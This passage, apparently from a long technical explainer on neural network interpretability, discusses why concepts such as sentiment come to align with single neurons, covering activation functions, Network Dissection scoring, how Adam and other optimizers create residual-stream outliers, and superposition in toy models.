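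Tanh must have influenced the beams through training rather than by squeezing the vectors into shape directly. In the example above, ordinary tanh turns the vector away from the axis, and in the main experiments it acted only after the layer that Bird measured. During training, gradient descent sends an error signal backwards through the network, and tanh multiplies each component of the signal by the slope of its curve at that unit. At the point (2, 0) the slopes are 0.07 and 1, so a signal of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 1). Unequal slopes turn the signal much as unequal forget gates turn a stored concept. Bird offers this explanation as a first approximation, and it does not predict where the clusters will form.

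The experiments also produced exceptions. Some deeper networks with the symmetric function formed clusters that did not lie along the unit axes. Some ordinary networks with only 12 units had unusually few vectors near the axes. The beams midway between axes also matter for single-neuron findings, because a concept represented there depends on several units at once.

The scale is tiny compared with the sentiment model's 4,096 cells, and Bird judged the clusters from density plots, without a statistical measure. One of the few numbers given, the rise in plotted points from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training with ordinary tanh, exaggerates the effect, because in an 18-unit layer a vector on one axis appears in 17 different planes and is counted each time.

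A cluster does not have to correspond to a concept, either. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird examined a few hand-picked axes of a network trained on photographs. One was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which Bird interpreted as a contrast between water or sky and woodland. Several other axes responded in nearly the same way, and some axes showed no such difference between categories.

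### Scoring units against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* tested for concepts directly, and in much larger networks. Bau and colleagues assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values across the data set. They then compared those regions with the outlines of each concept:

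IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counted as a detector if its score for some concept was above 0.04. That is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found units for buses and aeroplanes that scored above 0.25, which for regions of equal size means sharing more than 40% of their area.

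A unit that qualified as a detector for several concepts was labeled only with the highest-scoring one. The count of detectors therefore shows how many concepts have a unit that tracks them to some degree, but not whether those units respond to anything else. As a partial check on the labels, people looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people.

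Under this scoring method, the full rotation removed 80% of the distinct detectors, and the count fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained to recognize places and the other objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped further in the places network, which started with more.

Algebraically, a rotated layer can always support the same classifications, but training might not find the weights to do so. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing the lower layers of the places network, rotating their output, and retraining the top three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotated values, and to 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Godfrey and colleagues did see a loss in their small classifier, but they rotated the values before a ReLU,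 which then destroyed information. The AlexNet rotation came after the ReLU, so the weight matrix that followed could absorb it.

### Why random directions looked just as good

A comparison in the Network Dissection work suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random directions, even in AlexNet. After rotating AlexNet's layer, Zhou and colleagues picked the best direction for each of several concepts. For heads, the images that most activated the chosen direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap with labelled heads across the whole data set was lower than the original unit's.

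A trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the few images that lie furthest along any direction are likely to be near one another and look alike. Their similarity is weak evidence that one direction matches a concept better than another.

Even a full scoring against random directions is a lenient test, because units can match concepts better than typical directions do while some other set of axes might match better still. In their work on language models, de Varda and colleagues therefore also estimate the best score any set of axes could reach, using gradient descent to search for the rotation that best matches a chosen target.

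### Taking the activation function away

Something other than ReLU could in principle explain why AlexNet's detectors align with single neurons. Godfrey and colleagues applied the same scoring to ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier in which blocks of layers add their results to a running vector. In the standard design, a ReLU acts on that vector after each addition, and rotation reduced the share of interpretable units. Rotation did not reduce it in a version without this ReLU, or in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so the modified ResNet is the better evidence. It supports, at a realistic scale, what Bird's autoencoders suggest, which is that units stand out from other directions where a function acts on each unit separately.

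Batch normalization complicates this account. It also works unit by unit, shifting and rescaling each unit's values to a standard range, yet the number of detectors fell markedly when Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that putting all units on the same scale makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but they did not test this. The finding may not extend to other designs. ResNet-152 uses batch normalization throughout and had more distinct detectors than any other network in their comparison. However, its last layer is also much wider than AlexNet's, and tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer increased the count too.

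### Is the single neuron a quirk?

The LSTM's architecture plausibly explains why the model represented sentiment in a single neuron, but it does not follow that the model learned sentiment because of its architecture.

Bau and colleagues varied the task while keeping the AlexNet design almost unchanged, and the concepts that units detected changed too. Networks trained to recognize places developed the largest number of distinct detectors. Those trained without human labels, for example to solve image jigsaw puzzles or to predict the sound that goes with a video, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey images developed almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input. The rotation experiments instead kept everything the network had learned and changed only how that learning lined up with the units. Training without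 labels can still produce recognizable units, such as the sentiment neuron. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many of them in both supervised and unsupervised image models.

Where a network places concepts may still affect how well it learns them. An LSTM that can clear one concept without disturbing another may learn to track both more easily, in which case alignment would be useful to the model rather than a side effect. The retraining of AlexNet cannot rule this out, because its lower layers had already learned their features with the ordinary axes in place. Bird's symmetric networks are more relevant because they never had special axes. On standardized photographs, they reconstructed images with lower error than the ordinary networks in every design tested, although the ordinary networks did better in a few other comparisons. So at least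 in small autoencoders, special axes were not needed for good performance and often accompanied worse performance. However, reconstruction does not require a network to forget selectively, and none of these experiments used an LSTM or text.

The argument also applies to some parts of a transformer more than others. Neurons in its feed-forward layers have activation functions, so they have the same architectural reason to align with concepts as AlexNet's units. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, which makes it similar to the ResNet without the final ReLU. Its units should therefore be no more meaningful than other directions unless something outside the architecture, such as the optimizer, makes them so.

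## How does the optimizer push information onto single coordinates?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. A weight's gradient is how fast the model's prediction error, or loss, rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with gradients estimated from small batches of data. Adam, long the default for training language models, first divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes training depend on the choice of axes.

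### One step before and after a rotation

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it changes the weight by

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradient is always 10. On the first step the corrected averages are g and g², so every weight moves up or down by almost exactly η.

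If two weights have a gradient of (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent changes them by (−0.3, −0.1) and Adam changes them by (−0.1, −0.1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, as in the sentiment and formality example, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41). Gradient descent then takes a step of (−0.283, 0.141), which is the same (−0.3, −0.1) as before in the original coordinates. Adam takes a step of (−0.1, 0.1), which is (−0.14, 0) in the original coordinates, so it now moves only the first weight instead of moving both equally.

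Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the general argument for SGD. If R rotates the weights w, it rotates the gradient ∇f(w) in the same way, so

Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w))

and the whole training run rotates with the coordinates. Adam breaks this pattern because squaring a rotated gradient coordinate by coordinate gives a different result from rotating the squares. Squaring does work with reorderings and sign flips, as Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out. Those are also the changes of coordinates that can pass through tanh without loss. Like tanh, Adam singles out a set of axes without favouring any one of them, or either end of an axis.

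The usual axes seem to help Adam. Maes and colleagues randomly rotated gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting steps back. When they rotated all the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 together, training slowed by 16%. Training slowed by 96% for a small image transformer and hardly changed for ResNet-50.

This doesn't explain why large values would gather on single coordinates. In the example, Adam's first step in the original coordinates spreads the change evenly over both weights. The evidence that Adam concentrates large values on single coordinates comes from experiments on trained networks, and the exact mechanism is still unclear.

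### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream is useful for studying the optimizer's influence because the architecture gives the stream's axes almost no special role. The weight matrices that read from the stream and write to it can compensate for a rotation of those axes. A feature stored along a random direction in a stream of d units should have about 1/√d of its size on each unit, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

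Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier in a large batch of text.

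For a measure that does not need a threshold, they used *kurtosis*, which describes how heavily a set of numbers depends on its extremes. For an activation vector with values x₁ to x_d and mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. Making one of 1,000 such numbers 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 83. Many papers subtract 3 and report the *excess* kurtosis.

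If every feature lay along a random direction, its contributions to the units would resemble draws from a bell curve, and so would the sum of all the features. Kurtosis well above 3 therefore shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 does not rule this out, because features aligned with the axes could also have values that follow a bell curve. In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues rotated the same vectors at random.

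They first suspected layer normalization, which rescales the stream's vector before it enters a layer. The standard version subtracts the mean across units and gives each unit its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. They trained a model without the subtraction and with one scale shared by all units. It performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

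Limited numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose some of the small number's digits. A model might avoid this by keeping large and small features on different coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should harm it. Elhage and colleagues rotated the model with the shared scale, and its loss changed less than it does between training runs that start from different random weights.

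They also trained two models with random rotations built in, to see whether precision mattered during training. One used the same rotation between the stream and every layer, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as the original, so transformers do not need outlier coordinates to perform well. In both, the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation into the coordinates in which the layers compute. With separate rotations, only slight traces of the outliers remained.

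The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when many layers share those axes. Adam, which rescales gradients along these same axes, was the most likely remaining cause, but Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because another mechanism could still be involved.

### Changing the optimizer

A more direct test is to train the same model with different optimizers. With Adam, a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories reaches an excess kurtosis above 100. With SGD and momentum, which follows a running average of gradients and doesn't favor any coordinate axes, the same model stays near 0 throughout training. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps but reaches the same loss, so the lack of outliers doesn't mean the model has learned less.

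*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. RMSProp divides by gradient size as Adam does, but it divides the current gradient rather than a running average of gradients, so the division alone is enough to produce outliers.

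The researchers' own optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and division in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It still treats some axes as special, but these are random and differ from one set of weights to the next, much like the separate rotations in Elhage's model. OrthoAdam performed nearly as well as Adam. This fits Maes and colleagues' finding that Adam slowed down less when they rotated each layer separately than when they rotated all the weights together.

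Other researchers reached a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates chosen from the gradients. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that, in models of 130 million parameters, whether the optimizer divided along the original axes or rotated ones determined how strong the outliers were, regardless of batch size.

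Normalization and softmax also contribute. All five models in the table used a single normalization scale for all units and a modified softmax, the function that sets how much attention each token receives. Standard softmax forces the attention weights to add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the attention must go somewhere, usually to the first token. The modified version allows the weights to add up to almost 0. When Kaul and colleagues put standard softmax back, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 323. Restoring layer normalization instead raised it to 188, and a simpler normalization with a separate scale for each unit raised it to 381.

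Elhage's team showed that outliers can form without a separate scale for each unit. Kaul's results show that such scales can produce outliers even when Adam no longer works along the usual axes. Finding outliers after removing one cause is therefore weak evidence of how much that cause contributed when both were present.

### Which optimizers respect rotations?

Singh gives a general test for models in which two weight matrices U and V affect the output only through their product UVᵀ. Multiplying both by the same rotation Q leaves the product unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. An optimizer that respects rotations should then reach the same product from either starting point. If its update depends only on the current gradient matrix G, it passes exactly when one can write the update as

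H(GGᵀ)G

where H is some function that returns a matrix. Rotating G to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update simply rotates along with the gradient.

Gradient descent passes, as do Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number. Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, Lion and signum fail because they apply a nonlinear operation to individual coordinates. Singh tested all nine on recovering a simple 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements, a problem with many exact solutions. In the main comparison, every run with a passing optimizer came closer to the true matrix than any run with a failing one, but the gap was small. The worst run with a passing optimizer had a relative error of 0.313, and the best run with a failing one had a relative error of 0.337.

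Sensitivity to rotation explains only part of Adam's disadvantage there. Singh removed this sensitivity but still gave different rows of a matrix different step sizes, which closed about 30% of the gap to the version with one shared number. Singh attributes the rest to the unequal step sizes, which also make Adam fast. The shared-number version needed about eight times as many steps to fit the measurements.

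The same symmetry exists in a transformer's attention heads. A head compares tokens using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and its scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, where numbers wrap around after 46. In some pairs, one copy had rotated query and key matrices, which left its initial function unchanged. In others, the copies differed only by a tiny random disturbance. Under Adam, the rotated pair's outputs separated at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the disturbed pair's. By the end of training, the rotated pair's W_QᵀW_K products differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the disturbed pair. With Muon, both kinds of pair drifted apart equally, which suggests numerical error rather than sensitivity to rotation.

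The products differed, so Adam did not just store the same solution along different axes. The axes can therefore affect what a network learns as well as where it stores it, at least in a small model whose attention has no biases or extra normalization to break the symmetry.

### What happens with Muon?

Muon can be used to test this at a larger scale, because rotating the coordinates rotates its updates in the same way, and it trains almost as fast as Adam. Muon keeps a running average G of each weight matrix's gradient. Like any matrix, G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the amount by which G stretches vectors along each of them. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which makes all the nonzero amounts equal. It therefore equalizes step sizes across the gradient's own directions, which need not line up with single coordinates, whereas Adam equalizes them across individual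 weights.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers usually still use Adam for parts of the model such as embeddings and biases. The embedding matrix gives each token its starting vector in the residual stream, so Adam can still favour the stream's axes there. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

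| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings and one shared normalization scale | 66.69 |
| The same, plus a learned projection after the embeddings | 0.04 |

Using Muon for everything except the embeddings lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings too removed most of the remaining kurtosis, as did sharing one normalization scale. The learned projection is a matrix that mixes the embedding coordinates before they enter the residual stream, so the embeddings can be trained with Adam without carrying Adam's preferred axes into the stream. With all the changes, Park and colleagues saw no outliers emerge, even over a trillion tokens of training.

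They did not train a model with Adam and both architectural changes, so the table cannot show whether Muon was necessary. Kaul and colleagues' Adam model had a shared scale and still reached a kurtosis of 140, which suggests that changing the normalization alone would not have been enough. The sizes of the kurtosis figures are not comparable, though, because wider models tend to score higher. Kaul and colleagues calculate that a single dominant unit produces a kurtosis roughly proportional to the number of units.

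But respecting rotations evidently does not guarantee small outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos et al., 2025) trained models with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, even though both pass Singh's test. The separate scales in normalization do not explain why Shampoo would do worse than Adam. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce outliers in pretrained models, also reports large outliers with both Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

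The optimizer seems to matter less during fine-tuning, when a model has already learned most of its representation. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on another two.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists Kimi K2, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the released models trained with Muon. Kurtosis figures for these models do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether their residual streams have weaker outliers than those of comparable models trained with Adam.

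### Outliers are not concept neurons

Outlier units often respond in much the same way to every input, so a large value on one unit does not show that the model has isolated a concept there. Kaul and colleagues found that the same units were outliers whatever text they gave a model, and they suspect that these units are a by-product of the optimizer and represent nothing meaningful in the text. A unit that always has the value 20 contributes heavily to kurtosis but carries no information about whether a review is favourable.

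The outlier may still be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a model in which one unit had large values on all tokens, and argues that such units let a model control the strength of the others. Normalization divides a vector by the typical size of its values. If 100 units all have the value 1, normalization leaves them unchanged. If one of them rises to 30, the typical size becomes 3.16, and the other 99 shrink to 0.32. When the researchers gave the model a learned scale for each unit before normalization, so that it could make this adjustment directly, no unit was persistently large. On this account, the outlier is more than a by-product because it adjusts the strength of the other units, but it still doesn't detect a concept.

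A concept neuron can also leave kurtosis unchanged. Suppose one of 1,000 units is +1 for every favourable review and −1 for every unfavourable one, while the other units have values of a similar size. The unit isolates sentiment in every review, but its value is not unusually large in any single activation vector. Kurtosis can therefore be high when there are no concept neurons and close to 3 when there are some.

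The experiments with SGD and OrthoAdam show that the optimizer can make some coordinates much larger than others, but not that it moves concepts such as sentiment onto single units. Testing that would require scoring units against labelled concepts, as in *Network Dissection*, in models that differ only in their optimizer.

### Where the architecture has already chosen the axes

The optimizer matters most in places like the residual stream, where a rotation need not change the loss. Training with SGD then gives single units no advantage over other directions, so if information in a trained model still concentrates on single units, an optimizer such as Adam may be the cause.

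Gates or activation functions act on each unit separately in an LSTM's memory cells and in the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward block. The gradient therefore depends on the axes, whether the optimizer is SGD or Adam. This can be enough to align information with single units, as it was in Bird's tanh autoencoders, which did not use Adam.

The sentiment neuron is an LSTM cell, and the LSTM's gates could have favoured a single unit under any optimizer. Radford's team trained the model with Adam and used weight normalization, which splits each unit's incoming weights into a length and a direction and trains the two separately. Both methods treat coordinates or units individually, so they may have strengthened the alignment of sentiment with a single unit, but the published accuracies don't show how much of it came from them rather than from the gates.

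The optimizer's contribution to the sentiment neuron remains unmeasured. To measure it, one could retrain the LSTM on the same reviews using SGD with momentum and no weight normalization. The retrained model would have to predict text as well as the original, because poor training also lowers sentiment accuracy. The test would need several runs, because single-unit effects vary between networks. If one unit still classified sentiment almost as accurately as all 4,096 together, the architecture would be enough to explain the neuron.

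## Why do most neurons respond to several concepts?

Many of the units that researchers examine are polysemantic, even though gates and activation functions favour placing concepts on single units. For example, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses a neuron in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. A rotation like the one in the two-unit example could produce such a mixture, but the best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, such a network cannot have a separate unit for each concept, so some units must respond to several.

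### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to watch this happen. The input is a list x of n numbers called features, each standing for one concept. A feature is zero when its concept is absent and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct the features:

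x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction along which the network stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, and b is a constant (the bias) added to each result. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighting each feature's error by its *importance*, which represents how much the concept matters to the network's task.

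Elhage and colleagues gave this network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five in directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose the first of these directions lies exactly along unit 1. The unit's value is then

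unit 1 = x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

The weights are the cosines of the angles between the unit and the five directions. Even a unit that points exactly along feature 1 therefore responds to the other four, which is called *interference*. Rotating the layer could remove interference between sentiment and formality, but not among these five features, because only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

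ReLU and the bias can remove much of the interference. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative ones. A negative bias removes the two 0.31s but also lowers the output for feature 1, which lengthening all five directions corrects. With directions about 1.2 times as long and a bias of about −0.45, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. Weaker values still come out too low, with a true value of 0.5 becoming 0.28.

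The error can be much larger when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their directions add up to a vector in the direction of feature 2. The output is then 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present.

### Why rare features can share

Such collisions matter less when features are rare. If each of the five features appears in half of all inputs, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain at least two of them. If each appears in 5% of inputs, only 2.3% do.

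Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare using a single unit for two features with using it for only one. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the shared unit holds their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present and cancel out. That happens with probability p² and makes both outputs wrong, for an expected error of 2p². Storing f₁ alone and always answering 0 for f₂ gives an expected error of p, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. For features present in 1% of inputs, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is 50 times as much.

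The saving from sharing a unit between features depends on ReLU. The best linear readout of that unit leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. So a linear probe can score poorly on a concept that the network's next layer could recover well.

### Which features get a dimension of their own?

A feature in these models can get its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or be dropped. Its importance and frequency both affect which of these happens. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When they made that feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

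Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived exact thresholds for a related model, which has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. A feature's weight v in that sum is its importance. At the optimum, the feature

- has its own dimension if v > λ
- shares dimensions if 2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ
- is absent if v < 2λ/(k − 1)

Here λ depends on the number of features and the number of dimensions available to represent them, and k is the features' kurtosis, which rises as they become rarer. For a feature that is absent from most inputs and otherwise equally likely to be +a or −a, k is 1 divided by the fraction of inputs in which it is present. If features are present in one fifth of inputs, k is 5, and those with between 50% and 100% of the threshold importance share dimensions. If they are present in 1% of inputs, k is 100, and the range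 widens to between about 2% and 100%. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

A feature that is important enough gets its own dimension no matter how rare the features are. With N features and D dimensions, if the other N − 1 features are equally important, this feature needs to be (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of them. For six features and three dimensions, that factor is 2.5.

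### From dimensions to neurons

Having a dimension of its own does not give a feature its own neuron. The reconstruction depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same if one rotates h, so a dedicated direction can run diagonally across many units. To give the units a special role, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

They trained this version with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each frequency they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

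| Inputs in which each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| About 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% or less | 0 | 5 |

Between 20% and 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared two neurons. At 4% or less, every feature activated its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so all ten features fit, but each neuron responds to four of them.

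In this task, the hidden ReLU only restricts how the network can store features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network on a task that does require a ReLU, outputting the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The same shift occurred as features became rarer, and neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated longest. Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones. A single feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the others appear only at lower values, so anyone who looked only at its top examples would mistake it for a neuron that responds to one concept.

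### Sharing by accident

Neurons can mix concepts even when a network has enough neurons to represent each concept separately. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) trained a network much like the first toy model but with at least as many neurons as features. They added an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, which favours storing each feature on one neuron.

Which neuron a feature ends up on depends on the random starting weights. Reconstruction makes a feature's weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose one step adds 10% and subtracts 0.005. A weight of 0.08 rises to 0.083 and a weight of 0.03 falls to 0.028. Over many steps, only the largest weight remains and the others shrink to zero.

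Two features have their largest starting weight on the same one of m neurons with probability 1/m. Half of the time the two weights have opposite signs, and ReLU can then separate the features as it does for f₁ and f₂, so nothing pushes them apart. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. With n features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

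n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and still gives 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths matched the formula fairly well. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

The weak point is that the training data never contain two features at once, so features can share a neuron without penalty. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes appeared together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated concepts seldom occur together.

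### Telling the two causes apart

Training the same network at several layer widths and measuring how quickly the mixed neurons disappear could help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Superposition should end once there are as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing shrinks only in inverse proportion to the width, and some should remain until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. In a real network, however, nobody knows how many features there are.

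Another way to distinguish accident from superposition is to train the network several times from different random weights. If the pairings are accidental, they should differ each time. Superposition can favour particular pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to end up on opposite sides of the same dimension. But if the features are independent and equally common, superposition would not favour any pair, so finding different pairs each time would not rule it out.

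Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a way to separate features that share a neuron by accident. They would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training. The copies may then specialize, but that alone would not show that the sharing was accidental, because a network with too few neurons for its features would also benefit from an extra one. The size of the drop in error would be more informative, since separating two features that shared a neuron harmlessly should barely reduce the error.

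Overlapping directions do not show that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Two features on opposite ends of one neuron's range overlap completely, even in a layer with hundreds of unused neurons. Showing it requires counting the features that can be recovered. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to mixed neurons in a trained model.

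Some tests cannot distinguish these explanations from a simple rotation. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for better directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They grouped similar activation vectors and used the centre of each group as a direction. The five images that most activated such a direction resembled one another more than those for a typical neuron. Superposition predicts this result, but rotating perfectly separate features would produce it too. The score also relies on a handful of top images, a method that misled Szegedy's team about random directions.

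Even telling which neurons respond to several concepts is difficult. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that a neuron may appear to do so when it responds to one word with several meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that the most active neurons in GPT-2 for favourable and unfavourable film reviews overlap by more than 60%, but that overlap would include any neuron that is highly active for all film reviews.

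### Concepts that occur together

Most of the toy models assume that features are independent, but words in real text are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the basic toy network on passages from Wikipedia, with each of its 10,000 features recording whether a common word appeared in the passage. Interference could help the network reconstruct these features. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one word helps the network correctly reconstruct the other.

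With only 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Elhage and colleagues had seen an extreme case of this, in which a network with too few dimensions stored only the sum of two features that always appeared together and lost the difference between them.

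A network could give a broad concept such as sentiment its own dimension in this way even if each word that expresses it is rare. If 100 words of praise each have a correlation of 0.1 with every other, the direction that weights them all equally has 10.9 times the variance of a single word, while every direction at right angles to it within the group has 0.9 times. A network with room for only one of these directions would lose least by storing the one that all the words share.

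### Why sentiment is a favourable case

Sentiment is both frequent and useful in a corpus of product reviews, because almost every review has a tone that affects its word choice throughout. In the toy models, such a concept is a strong candidate for its own dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise suggests that rare features suit superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 other features of equal importance, sentiment would be certain to have its own dimension under the formula of Scherlis and colleagues if it were about 24 times as important as each of the others. That seems plausible for the tone of a review compared with a typical detail such as the colour of a hammock.

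If sentiment shares a neuron with another concept by accident, the sharing is also less likely to last. It is harmless only if the two concepts rarely appear together, and sentiment appears with nearly everything else a review can mention.

Sentiment also takes little memory to store. A network that predicts reviews may need just a running estimate of tone, without a record of which words set it or when. By contrast, Shi and colleagues describe experiments on small recurrent networks that had to repeat each input after a delay, and so had to store both which features appeared and how long ago. In networks with a two-dimensional state, the solutions they analysed kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with longer delays.

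Praise and complaint might even be two features that the model stores at opposite ends of one unit. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement for features that exclude each other, and praise and complaint seldom appear together in a short review. On this reading, two features share the sentiment unit, and people see a single concept only because they think of praise and complaint as one scale.

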